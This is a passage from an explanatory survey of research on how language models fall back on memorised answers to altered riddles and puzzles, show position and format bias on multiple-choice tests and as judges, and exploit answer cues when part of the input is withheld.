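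To measure recitation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle's words and asked it to continue the text exactly. They then compared how closely a model could reproduce a riddle with how often it solved that riddle and its altered version, controlling for overall differences between models and between riddles. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of solving the real riddle by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered one by 0.76. A model that would otherwise solve an altered riddle half the time would then solve it about 43% of the time. This is the study's most direct evidence that memory of the original causes some of the errors, but the effect is modest, and Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 without making the same mistakes.

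The study also tested people, which the work on distractor clauses did not. Each of 100 adults answered three real riddles and three altered ones. They solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones, whereas the models did better on the real ones. People gave inventive explanations for 63% of the real riddles and 12% of the altered ones, compared with 83% and 50% for the models.

The human scores are good evidence that most of the altered riddles are clear. A few are doubtful, such as "Has keys and can open locks. What am I?", where the expected answer is a locksmith but the wording still suggests a trick answer. People faced the same wording, though, so it can't explain much of the gap. The scores are weaker evidence for the paper's claim that people reason more flexibly. Hardly any participants reported knowing the riddles (the researchers discarded only 8 of 600 answers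 for that reason), so they had no stock answer to resist. People who knew the original riddles by heart might also get the altered versions wrong.

The main limitation is that none of the models used extended reasoning, according to Fascendini and colleagues, who switched it off for Qwen3.5 because its answers kept timing out. The models had to write only a one-sentence explanation, so their answers were close to first responses, which a reasoning model might correct before answering.

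### Why a likely answer attracts a model

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues found a related weakness by changing the background assumptions of a task and leaving the rest alone. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) describes such a task as a function f_w that turns an input x into an answer y, where w stands for the assumptions about the world. A model that has learned the general procedure should still do well when w changes. Across Wu and colleagues' 11 tasks, GPT-4 and the other models did substantially worse under the changed assumptions, with or without a chain of thought, though usually better than chance. A separate check showed that GPT-4 had generally understood the new assumptions, so misunderstanding was not the main cause. However, people also do worse under rules they haven't practised, so the gap may reflect lack of practice more than a shortcut.

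Thomas McCoy, who led the HANS study, offered an explanation with a different group of colleagues. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, start from the fact that language models learn mainly by predicting the next word. A model's task is then to find the most probable output for a given input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well an output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is. If a question has only one right answer, the first factor should be zero for every other answer, and the second shouldn't matter. But a trained model has only rough estimates of these probabilities, so it gives wrong outputs some chance of fitting, and the more common ones then have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues suggest only that a model should behave as if it did this calculation,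 not that it actually does it.

They tested the prediction on tasks where probability should be irrelevant, such as decoding messages written by shifting every letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of these messages when the answer was an ordinary sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. It was also better at shifts of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers, than at shifts of 2, which are no harder but much rarer. In one example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

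The same account fits the altered riddles. The horse's name is a very common continuation of the cowboy story, and a single changed word may not outweigh it. Fascendini and colleagues interpret their results similarly. This account also explains why errors would be frequent but not universal, since familiarity makes the usual answer more likely but not certain.

GPT-4 answered without a long chain of thought, so the group repeated some of the tests on an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) report that o1 found rare tasks almost as easy as common ones. It scored 99.9% at forming acronyms from the second letters of words and 100% with the first letters. But some differences between rare and common tasks reappeared when the tasks were harder, and the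 probability of the answer still mattered, though less than for GPT-4. On the letter-shifting task, accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The model also tended to write a longer chain of thought when the right answer was unlikely.

### Longer reasoning on altered puzzles

Extra reasoning on an altered puzzle could let a model check its first answer against the text, or it could give the model more chances to revert to the familiar version.

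Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found mostly drift. They altered 84 competition maths problems and wrote 80 altered puzzles, many with trivial answers. One is based on the Fibonacci rabbit puzzle, in which each pair of rabbits keeps producing new pairs and the solver must work out how many there will be. In the altered version the rabbits are "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and used the usual Fibonacci sequence. The same model answered correctly without extended reasoning.

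Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Recitation over Reasoning*, using 158 pairs of short Chinese text problems, mostly at elementary school level. In one pair, two cars start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other, and the question is how long they take to meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

Both groups tested some models with extended reasoning on and off, which gives a fairer comparison than testing two different models does. The table gives the percentage of altered problems these models solved.

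| Altered problems | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles of Jang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Puzzles of Jang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Puzzles of Jang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Puzzles of Jang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 |
| Text problems of Yan and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.8 | 25.1 |
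| Text problems of Yan and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.4 | 23.8 |

Reasoning made three models much worse on the puzzles and made little difference elsewhere. It did help Gemini 2.0 Flash when the familiar method was right, raising its score on Yan and colleagues' unaltered problems from 74% to 82%.

Models failed the puzzles even when they had taken in the stated conditions. Jang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the opening paragraphs of each answer took account of those conditions. With reasoning on, 96% of Qwen3-32B's answers did, but only 38% of those answers were correct. They also compared each paragraph of the reasoning on altered problems with a solution to the original problem and a solution to the altered one. In wrong answers, the reasoning increasingly resembled the solution to the original problem.

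Shorter reasoning doesn't help on every problem. When Jang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens, its score on altered AIME problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its score on the original versions fell from 73% to 29% because those problems need longer reasoning.

Other evidence favours longer reasoning. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. In one, the solver must measure out four litres with a set of jugs, but one jug already holds four litres, so no pouring is necessary. The reasoning model o3 solved 60% of the variants, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by 58% to 48%, and Claude Sonnet 4 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 54% to 46%. However, each pair consists of two different models, and in at least some pairs the one labelled as "thinking" is newer or larger, which may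 explain its higher score as much as the reasoning does. The advantage was also uneven, as Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 variants that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed but missed 25 that the older model solved.

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested newer models from eight companies on probability problems, with and without extended reasoning. The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 problems whose intuitive answers are wrong. Reasoning made only a modest difference on the textbook exercises but helped much more on the counterintuitive problems, for every company's model except Mistral's. The best score on the counterintuitive problems was 84%, from GPT-5.4 with reasoning on.

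For most of those 20 problems, Avena and colleagues retold a known paradox as a different story, so that the usual answer was still right but harder to recognise. Models scored over 20% lower on average on the disguised versions than on the classic ones. This suggests that recognising a problem had helped them, though a disguise can also make a problem harder to understand.

One of their problems reverses the usual answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep and offers the contestant the remaining door. Switching wins the car two times in three. In the new version, the contestant wants a valuable "golden" sheep, which the host can't tell from the ordinary one. The host opens another door, chosen at random from those that hide a sheep, and the contestant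 sees that it is the ordinary sheep.

The contestant should now keep the first door. The three possibilities were equally likely at the start:

- If the first door hides the golden sheep, the host can only reveal the ordinary one, so the chance of seeing it is 1.
- If the first door hides the car, the host chooses between the two sheep, so the chance is 1/2.
- If the first door hides the ordinary sheep, the host cannot reveal it, so the chance is 0.

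The probability that the first door hides the golden sheep is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 0) = 2/3, and switching wins only one time in three. Several models gave the classic advice to switch, so recall is a likely cause of the error. They could also have made a mistake in reasoning, because this problem, unlike the cowboy riddle, takes some working out even for a solver who notices the change.

The studies probably reach different results on longer reasoning because they use different problems. The correct answer to the rabbit puzzle is obvious from one word, so further reasoning adds little and may lead the model away from it. The golden sheep problem requires a calculation, which reasoning models are trained to do. The newer models in the study by Avena and colleagues may also be better at using the extra steps. None of these studies compares a 2026 model with and without reasoning on questions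 as simple as the altered riddles, so it is unclear whether longer reasoning still causes the harm that Jang and colleagues found.

### Did the models assume a typing error?

An assistant often has to guess what a user meant. If someone writes a famous puzzle with one odd word in it, a typing error is a reasonable guess, and answering the original puzzle may be the most useful response. On this view, the tests penalise models for making a sensible guess.

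One puzzle used by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues lends some support to the objection. In the original, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that at least two collide is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so none collide and the expected answer is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4, and one explained that it had taken the phrase to mean "randomly pick a direction". This was a reasonable reading of a badly written sentence, since a random choice requires more than one option.

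Another of their variants alters a well-known riddle in which a condemned man must choose between a burning room, a room of gunmen and a room of lions that have not eaten for three years. The lions are the safe choice because they must be dead. In the variant, the lions have gone without food for only three days. One model repeated the three days in its answer but still argued that the lions would be dead or too weak to attack. This mistake is harder to excuse because the model kept the new fact rather than correcting a supposed error in the question.

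Two groups tested the objection by telling models to take the text as written. Yan and colleagues told models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and that they should follow the literal meaning. With this instruction, OpenAI's o1 improved from 30% to 41% on altered problems, still far below its 86% on the originals. Across all models, the average gap between original and altered problems narrowed only from 52 points to 47. The instruction may have been unsuitable for the fifth of altered problems that have no solution, since telling a model that a problem is correct could encourage it to look for one.

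Jang and colleagues tried three versions of a note saying that the problem contained no typos. The best one raised Qwen3-32B's score by 13 points on altered AIME problems and by 10 points on altered MATH-500 problems, with no loss on the originals. They stress that the model still often fell back on familiar reasoning, but these are sizeable gains for one added note. A real share of the mistakes, though probably a minority, seems to occur because the model takes the altered wording for a typo, and a user can make this less likely by saying that the wording is intentional.

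### Competition problems that need a new method

Altered riddles and school problems are easy once the solver sees the change. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) alters problems from American high school competitions. Twelve doctoral students edited 279 problems, each in two ways. The simple edit changes the answer, but the original method still works. The hard edit changes about as little of the text, but the original method no longer works.

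In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random to give a presentation, and the solver must find the chance that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 consecutive groups, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the presenters have an order, and the solver must find the chance that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be consecutive, but the second presenter must also sit in the middle, which happens one time in three, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes worked out that the three had to be consecutive but ignored the order and answered 1/12.

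All 18 models did worse on the hard edits. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 94% on the originals, 95% on the simple edits and 78% on the hard ones, while GPT-4o scored 67%, 62% and 39%. The simple edits serve as a control, and o1-mini's score on them suggests that it had not just memorised answers. But the hard edits were designed to require more advanced mathematics, so a model could score lower on them either because it kept using the old method or because it couldn't find the new one.

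Huang and colleagues tried to separate these effects by examining 20 wrong answers each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from cases where the model had solved an easier version of the problem. They judged that 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's came from applying a remembered method or assumption that no longer held. For example, one problem originally asked for all the integers that satisfy an equation, and the altered version asked for only the smallest. o1-mini still listed all of them in 5 of 20 attempts. These samples are too small to compare the two models, and o1-mini made far fewer errors overall. For most models, fewer than 10% of the wrong answers on hard edits matched the answer to the original problem, a much weaker pattern than the near-uniform errors in the riddle study. However, a model can misapply the old method and still get a new number.

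Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt as a worked example. This helped nearly all the models on the simple edits, where they could copy the method. On the hard edits, it corrected many wrong answers but also introduced many new errors, and the net gain for most models was less than five points.

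## Reordered options and changed formats

Altered puzzles test whether a model changes its answer when it should. Researchers can also reorder the options of a multiple-choice question or change its layout, neither of which should affect the answer. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, and the model correctly answered A, heat. When heat was moved to B, then C, then D, the model still answered A, which was now electrical, then solar, then light. A test that used only the first order would have suggested that the model knew the answer.

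This is position bias, a change in the choice caused by where an option stands, with its content unchanged.

### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure is the spread. A researcher puts the right answer at A in every question and records the accuracy, then does the same for B, C and D. If acc(k) is the accuracy with the right answer at position k, then

spread = max acc(k) − min acc(k)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly wherever the right option is placed, and picks A on the other 40. It scores 100% when the right answers are all at A and 60% when they are all at B, C or D, so its spread is 40 points. On an ordinary test, with the right answers divided equally among the four positions, it scores 70%. A second model that answers the same 60 correctly and picks at random on the rest also averages 70%, but its spread is close to zero. Favoring A therefore gives a higher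 score than random guessing only if A is the right answer more than a quarter of the time.

A small spread does not mean that a model's answers are stable, since the second model changes its guesses all the time. Ok and colleagues separate how often answers change from where the changed answers go. They ask each question once per rotation of its options, so that every option stands once at every letter. If the model sticks to one option throughout, its answers to that question fall once on each letter. Only questions whose answers change can make some letters more popular than others, which gives an exact identity:

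SD of letter shares = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the share of questions whose chosen option changes, and the skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions alone. The model that answers A to 40 questions has a flip rate of 0.40 and a skew of 0.43, so the standard deviation over all its answers is 0.17. The random guesser has nearly the same flip rate and almost no skew.

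Recent models can have high flip rates while their scores hardly change. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 1,700 hard questions, with the answer options in eight different orders. When the order was reversed, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol changed 170 of its answers, but its score rose by only six questions. It lost 56 right answers, gained 62, and switched from one wrong option to another on 52 questions.

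Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently on a second run. To check, Song and colleagues also asked each question eight times in its original order. The clearest results came from 12 models built to imitate Jev, a commercial system that outputs a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. With the order unchanged, these models chose the same option all eight times on 92% to 100% of the questions. Across the eight different orders, they failed at least once on 23% to 64% of the questions they had first got right, a gap too large for random variation to explain.

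### A place or a label?

In the usual layout, the first option is also labelled A, so a model that favours it may be biased towards the position or the letter. A researcher can separate these biases by putting the labels out of order, for example with C beside the first option and A beside the third. A model biased towards the first position will then tend to choose C, while one biased towards the letter A will tend to choose the third option.

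This comparison goes back to Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), who tested 20 models in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. On MMLU, a standard exam covering 57 subjects, Llama-30B scored 68% when every right answer was at A and 41% when every right answer was at D. GPT-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, scored between 61% and 74% depending on where the right answers were placed. It led Llama-30B by 14 points with the answers in their original positions but trailed by three when they were all at A.

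Zheng and colleagues then calculated the model's accuracy separately for questions whose right answer was labelled A, B, C or D, and took the standard deviation of the four figures. For GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, this was 5.5 points in the normal layout, 5.1 with the labels shuffled and 1.0 with the labels removed. If the model had been biased only toward certain positions, shuffling the labels should have evened out the four accuracies. The researchers concluded that the differences came mainly from a bias toward particular letters, and that a bias toward positions was present but irregular.

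The shuffling result supports this better than the removal result. Without labels, GPT-3.5-turbo had to write out its chosen option in full, so removing them changed how it answered as well as the layout. Several other models also kept a pronounced bias after the labels were removed.

Later work often suggests that models' bias towards certain options depends more on position than on label. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which used legal questions, found a bias that was "positional first and token-dependent second", where the token is the option's letter. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models much longer lists, of up to 160 options, and their choices shifted towards the start of the list as it grew. The shift persisted when the numbering was reversed, so a bias towards low numbers does not explain it. The study by Song and colleagues also suggests a position bias.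 Each option kept its label when it moved, so a fixed bias towards one label would have favoured the same option every time.

Labels may reduce a bias towards the first position. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026) had ten language models write multiple-choice questions. Nearly all of them put the right answer at D too rarely, and when they wrote options without labels, the right answer moved towards the front. The cause evidently varies between models. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) used nonsense questions, whose content gives no clue to the answer. Some models chose by position, some by label, some by the pattern of right answers in the prompt's worked examples, and some by a combination.

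### Newer models and written reasoning

*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurement. They put the right answer at each position in turn for all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions and tested eight models with their extended reasoning modes off. The models either answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first, with or without five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the spread in percentage points for six of the models. The last column is for a Chinese version of the test, with a chain of thought and no examples.

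| Model | Direct, no examples | Direct, five examples | Chain of thought, no examples | Chain of thought, five examples | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 20.8 |

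With five direct-answer examples, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, fell by 56.9 points when the right answer moved from A to B. In the same setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 2.2 points with the position of the right answer. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models have much less position bias. This is true when comparing the smallest and largest models, but the models in between don't consistently follow this pattern. Qwen3-235B's accuracy varied more with answer position than Qwen3-32B's whenever it answered directly.

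Writing a chain of thought helped more consistently. It reduced the spread for six of the eight models when they were given no examples, and for seven when they were given some. With examples, GPT-5.2's spread rose from 2.2 to 8.1 points. Its spread of 20.8 points in Chinese is also odd, since it stayed between 4 and 6 points in Arabic, Japanese and Spanish. The Chinese test used only 1,425 questions, so chance could explain a spread of a point or two, but not 20.8. Li and colleagues don't explain this result.

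They also claim that models with extended reasoning are "almost immune" to position bias. On multiple-choice questions, they base this on two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V4 already had a small spread without extended reasoning, so most of the evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.2. They did not test GPT-5.2 with reasoning on. GPT-6.1-sol, reasoning at low effort on harder questions, changed a tenth of its answers when the options were reversed, though some of those changes must have been random.

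Reasoning probably helps most when a question has a right answer. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), four small models chose between economic options, which is a matter of preference, and a chain of thought increased the bias in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 on the study's scale, and for Qwen3 8B it also changed direction.

### Spacing, separators and layout

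Changes to a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing, capitalization or the punctuation between fields, can also affect how models respond. The best-known figures come from a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, reports that small format changes in that study moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the largest difference was 56 points, but the median over 53 tasks was 6.4.

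*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a later comparison of plain text and three structured formats. GPT-4 was less sensitive to format than GPT-3.5 but still affected, and no format was best overall. GPT-4 is now an old model. More recently, *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks in five formats and found sharp differences between the models. Much of the change in accuracy came from responses in which the scoring program could not find an answer, so a model may lose marks even when its answer to the question has not changed.

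Format sensitivity is weaker evidence of a shortcut than position bias is, because a colon or a line break doesn't predict which answer is right, so there is usually no cue for the model to exploit. It does make models harder to compare, since a ranking based on one format may not hold in another.

### Judges that change their verdict

Developers often use a language model as a judge, showing it two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. If the judge favours whichever response comes first, its verdict changes when the responses swap places. Such verdicts can also serve as training data, so this bias can affect more than test scores.

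Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had language models judge 1,120 pairs of responses in both orders. A judge could prefer either response or call them equal, and it was inconsistent if its verdict changed when the order was swapped. Llama3-8B-Instruct was inconsistent on 76.2% of pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite on 25.3%.

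Inconsistency alone doesn't prove position bias, since a judge's verdicts may also vary at random. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that two judges sometimes changed their verdicts when given exactly the same prompt again, even with settings meant to prevent this. If order has no effect, and the judge gives its three possible verdicts on a pair with probabilities p, q and r, two independent verdicts agree with probability p² + q² + r², which is at least 1/3. Random variation alone can therefore make a judge inconsistent on at most two-thirds of pairs on average. Llama3-8B-Instruct's rate was higher than that, so order must have influenced its verdicts. The other two rates could be partly or wholly due to random variation, and repeating each prompt in the same order would show how much.

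The direction of the changes is also informative, since random changes should favour neither position. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, on a set of text summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 pairs of verdicts that depended on the order of the summaries. It chose the summary in second place both times in 794 of these pairs, and the one in first place both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 such pairs and leaned much less towards second place, choosing it both times in 68 pairs and first place both times in 38.

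Some published figures for order bias are too high because of how researchers read the verdict. A quick method skips the written judgment and takes whichever of "A" or "B" has the higher probability of being the model's first word. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) examined 924 pairs on which the judge would not have begun with a verdict. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 89.7% of these pairs under the quick method, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote out its answer. Many multiple-choice studies, including those by Zheng et al. and Ok et al., read open-weight models in a similar way, so their figures may also overstate the bias of a model that answers in its own words.

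Feng and colleagues found that even strong judges such as Gemini-2.5-Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of pairs when the responses were close in quality. People were inconsistent on about a third of the difficult pairs. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to choose between a research proposal and a copy with a planted flaw. Even when they chose correctly in both orders, the order often changed their stated confidence and how long they reasoned, most of all for Anthropic's Opus models.

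Reward models are also sensitive to answer position. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found deviations of 2% to 28% across positions in every reward model it tested.

### What averaging repairs

The standard remedy is to ask the question in several orders and average the probabilities the model gives each option. With four options, four rotations place each option at each letter once, which takes four times as many queries. Any bias toward the letter A then helps each option equally.

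In the radiator question, Phi-3-mini assigned probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 to the correct answer, heat, in the three orders where it was not option A. Almost all the remaining probability went to option A, which was a different wrong answer each time. Heat therefore has by far the highest average probability across the four orders, although it lost in three of them. The model's probabilities did contain some information about the answer, which its bias toward option A had hidden.

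In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026) tested two small Qwen3 models on 1,200 questions. Averaging over four option orders raised accuracy from 49% to 55% for the 0.6B model and from 67% to 71% for the 1.7B model. They then compared the average over four rotations of the option list with the average over four rotations of the reversed list. The two averages still picked different options on 19% of questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one. A fixed preference for certain letters would mostly have cancelled out, so the models must also have been reacting to something else about the order, such as which options were next to each other.

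A method that takes less compute uses only two orders, the given one and its reverse, and multiplies each option's two probabilities. Reversal swaps A with D and B with C, so it cancels a bias toward A over D but not a bias toward the two outer letters over the two inner ones. In Ok and colleagues' study of 41 open-weight models, this roughly halved the average spread, from 16.7 points to 8.2, and raised accuracy by 2.8 points. But the share of questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 points, so much of the added stability came from consistent wrong answers, since averaging can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

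For judges, averaging has a further drawback. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, model a judge's preference between responses i and j as

log(p / (1 − p)) = s_i − s_j ± b

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers response i, s_i and s_j measure how highly it rates each response, and b is its bias toward the first position, added when i comes first and subtracted when i comes second. If s_i − s_j is 1 and b is 2, the judge prefers i 95% of the time when i comes first and 27% of the time when i comes second, for an average of 61%. Without position bias, it would prefer i 73% of the time, so averaging picks the right winner but understates the margin. Cai and colleagues therefore estimate b separately for each judge and remove it before combining judges.

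### A learned shortcut or a way of breaking ties?

Position bias could be harmless if it affects only answers that a model would have guessed anyway. A person who can't decide between two options may likewise just pick the first. Alternatively, the model may have learned a rule about positions that can change answers it would otherwise get right.

The equation for judges connects the two accounts, because order reverses the likelier verdict only when b is larger than the difference between the two opinions. A small b therefore matters only in near ties, while a large b can override a clear preference. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) similarly describes position bias as a bonus added to an option's score. The question is then how large the bonus is compared with the model's real preferences.

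For many models, a fixed preference for a letter or position seems to play a fairly small part. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, had already proposed that order matters when a model is unsure which of its leading options is right. Ok and colleagues found that changed answers were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. They also estimated each model's overall preference for each letter and divided it out, which made the changed answers less lopsided but hardly reduced their number. If a single rule such as "prefer A" had caused most of the changes, this correction should have prevented them. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges agreed with the reference verdict on 60% to 69% of the pairs where their own verdict stayed the same after a swap, and on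 only 47% to 51% of the pairs where it changed. They did no better than chance on the second group, so position did little to reduce their accuracy.

The tie-breaking account fits some small models less well. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's spread from 15.3 points to 56.9. The examples seem unlikely to have made the model uncertain about so many more questions, so they probably strengthened its bias toward a position. Phi-3-mini's answers about the radiator are another doubtful case, because among the options not at A, it gave heat far more probability than any other.

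Making the questions harder would not distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that position will matter more as the model becomes less sure. *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*, by Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino, varies uncertainty by giving models progressively less context. A better test would first ask each question several times without options, to find the ones that the model reliably answers correctly, and then ask those questions with the options in every order. If position is only a tie-breaker, the order should have almost no effect on the answers.

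Reordering the options would show whether position can override knowledge, but not whether the preference for a position is a learned shortcut. It would be one only if the model learned it because position predicted the right answer in the training data. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama models of different sizes preferred different letters despite having the same training data, which suggests that uneven answer keys are not the whole cause. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same questions, with the right answers evenly placed for some copies and mostly at one letter for others. If the preference is a learned shortcut, it should shift toward the letter that was most often right in training.

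## Tests that withhold part of the input, and comparisons with fresh test items

In a partial-input test, researchers remove a necessary part of the prompt, such as the question, the passage or the image, and have the model answer anyway. If it still beats chance, models can do well on the benchmark in a way its designers did not intend. This kind of heuristic may work on only one benchmark, so researchers also compare scores on old test items with scores on newly written ones.

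### Inference without the premise

Niven and Kao ran a test of this kind when they withheld the claim and the reason from BERT. In the best-known early example, published a year before theirs, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier to label sentence pairs as entailment, contradiction or neutral from the hypothesis alone (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*). The classifier only counted words and pairs of adjacent words, but it was right on 67% of SNLI, a large inference dataset, and on about 53% of MNLI. Always giving the most common label would score about 35%.

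The cues came from how people wrote the data. Crowd workers were given a premise and wrote one sentence that followed from it, one that might be true and one that contradicted it. To contradict a premise, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out most activities. Sentences that followed from the premise were often short and generic, with "animal" in place of "dog". Sentences that might be true were longer because workers added a reason or purpose. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their example included "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick".

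Gururangan and colleagues then tested three stronger models that saw both sentences. The best of them scored 93% on the SNLI items that the simple classifier had labelled correctly and 73% on the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. But the classifier got all the remaining items wrong, so a model that used only the same cues would have too. The best model scored 73% on them, so it must also have used something else, most likely the premise.

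### Choosing an answer without the question

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) applied the idea to large language models. Their prompts showed the four options of a multiple-choice question without the question, after some worked examples in the same form. They tested four open-weight models on MMLU, on ARC (school science) and on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of a text. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did better than always picking the most common answer letter. Llama-2-70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag. In that benchmark, people wrote the right endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so differences in style may have revealed the answers.

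One of the three explanations the researchers considered was that the models had memorised the answer key. To test this, they showed the models each question with all four options identical or blank, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well. Scores beat the baseline in only one case, and only slightly. This is good evidence that the models had not memorised the letters, though they could still have remembered the wording of an answer.

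Another explanation was that some options look true on their own, so Balepur and colleagues asked the models to judge each option separately. A model that called k options true, including the right one, scored 1/k, its chance of picking the right one at random from those k. It scored 0 if it called only wrong options true, and 1/4 if it called all four options false. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, so they must also have been comparing options.

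The last explanation was that the models worked out the missing question. When told to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it, they did about as well as when they chose an option directly. The researchers examined 43 cases in which Llama-2 wrote an answerable question for an ARC item and picked the right option. In 42% of these cases, its question meant the same as the original, though never in the same words. A model that reconstructs the question and answers it uses knowledge the benchmark was meant to test, so a high score without the question does not always come from a trivial cue.

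Newer models more often choose the right answer without seeing the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 models, and GPT-5 answered 56% of ARC questions correctly from the options alone. The researchers also read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote for their ARC choices. Some explanations relied on shallow cues, as when a model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it chose the right option and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. However, ARC has been public since 2018, so a model may partly remember a question that it seems to infer. Its written explanation may also differ from the process that produced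 the answer.

In one item, Gemini 2.5 Pro used a shallow cue to choose the correct answer without seeing the question. The question asked what could best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The model chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the bottle.

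In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) estimated how much the options reveal in total about the correct answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without the question, then tested it on items it had not seen. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Benchmark | Chance | Options only, after training |
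|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 |

These figures include lucky guesses. If the options give away the answer to a share k of the questions, and the model guesses the rest with a chance c of being right, then

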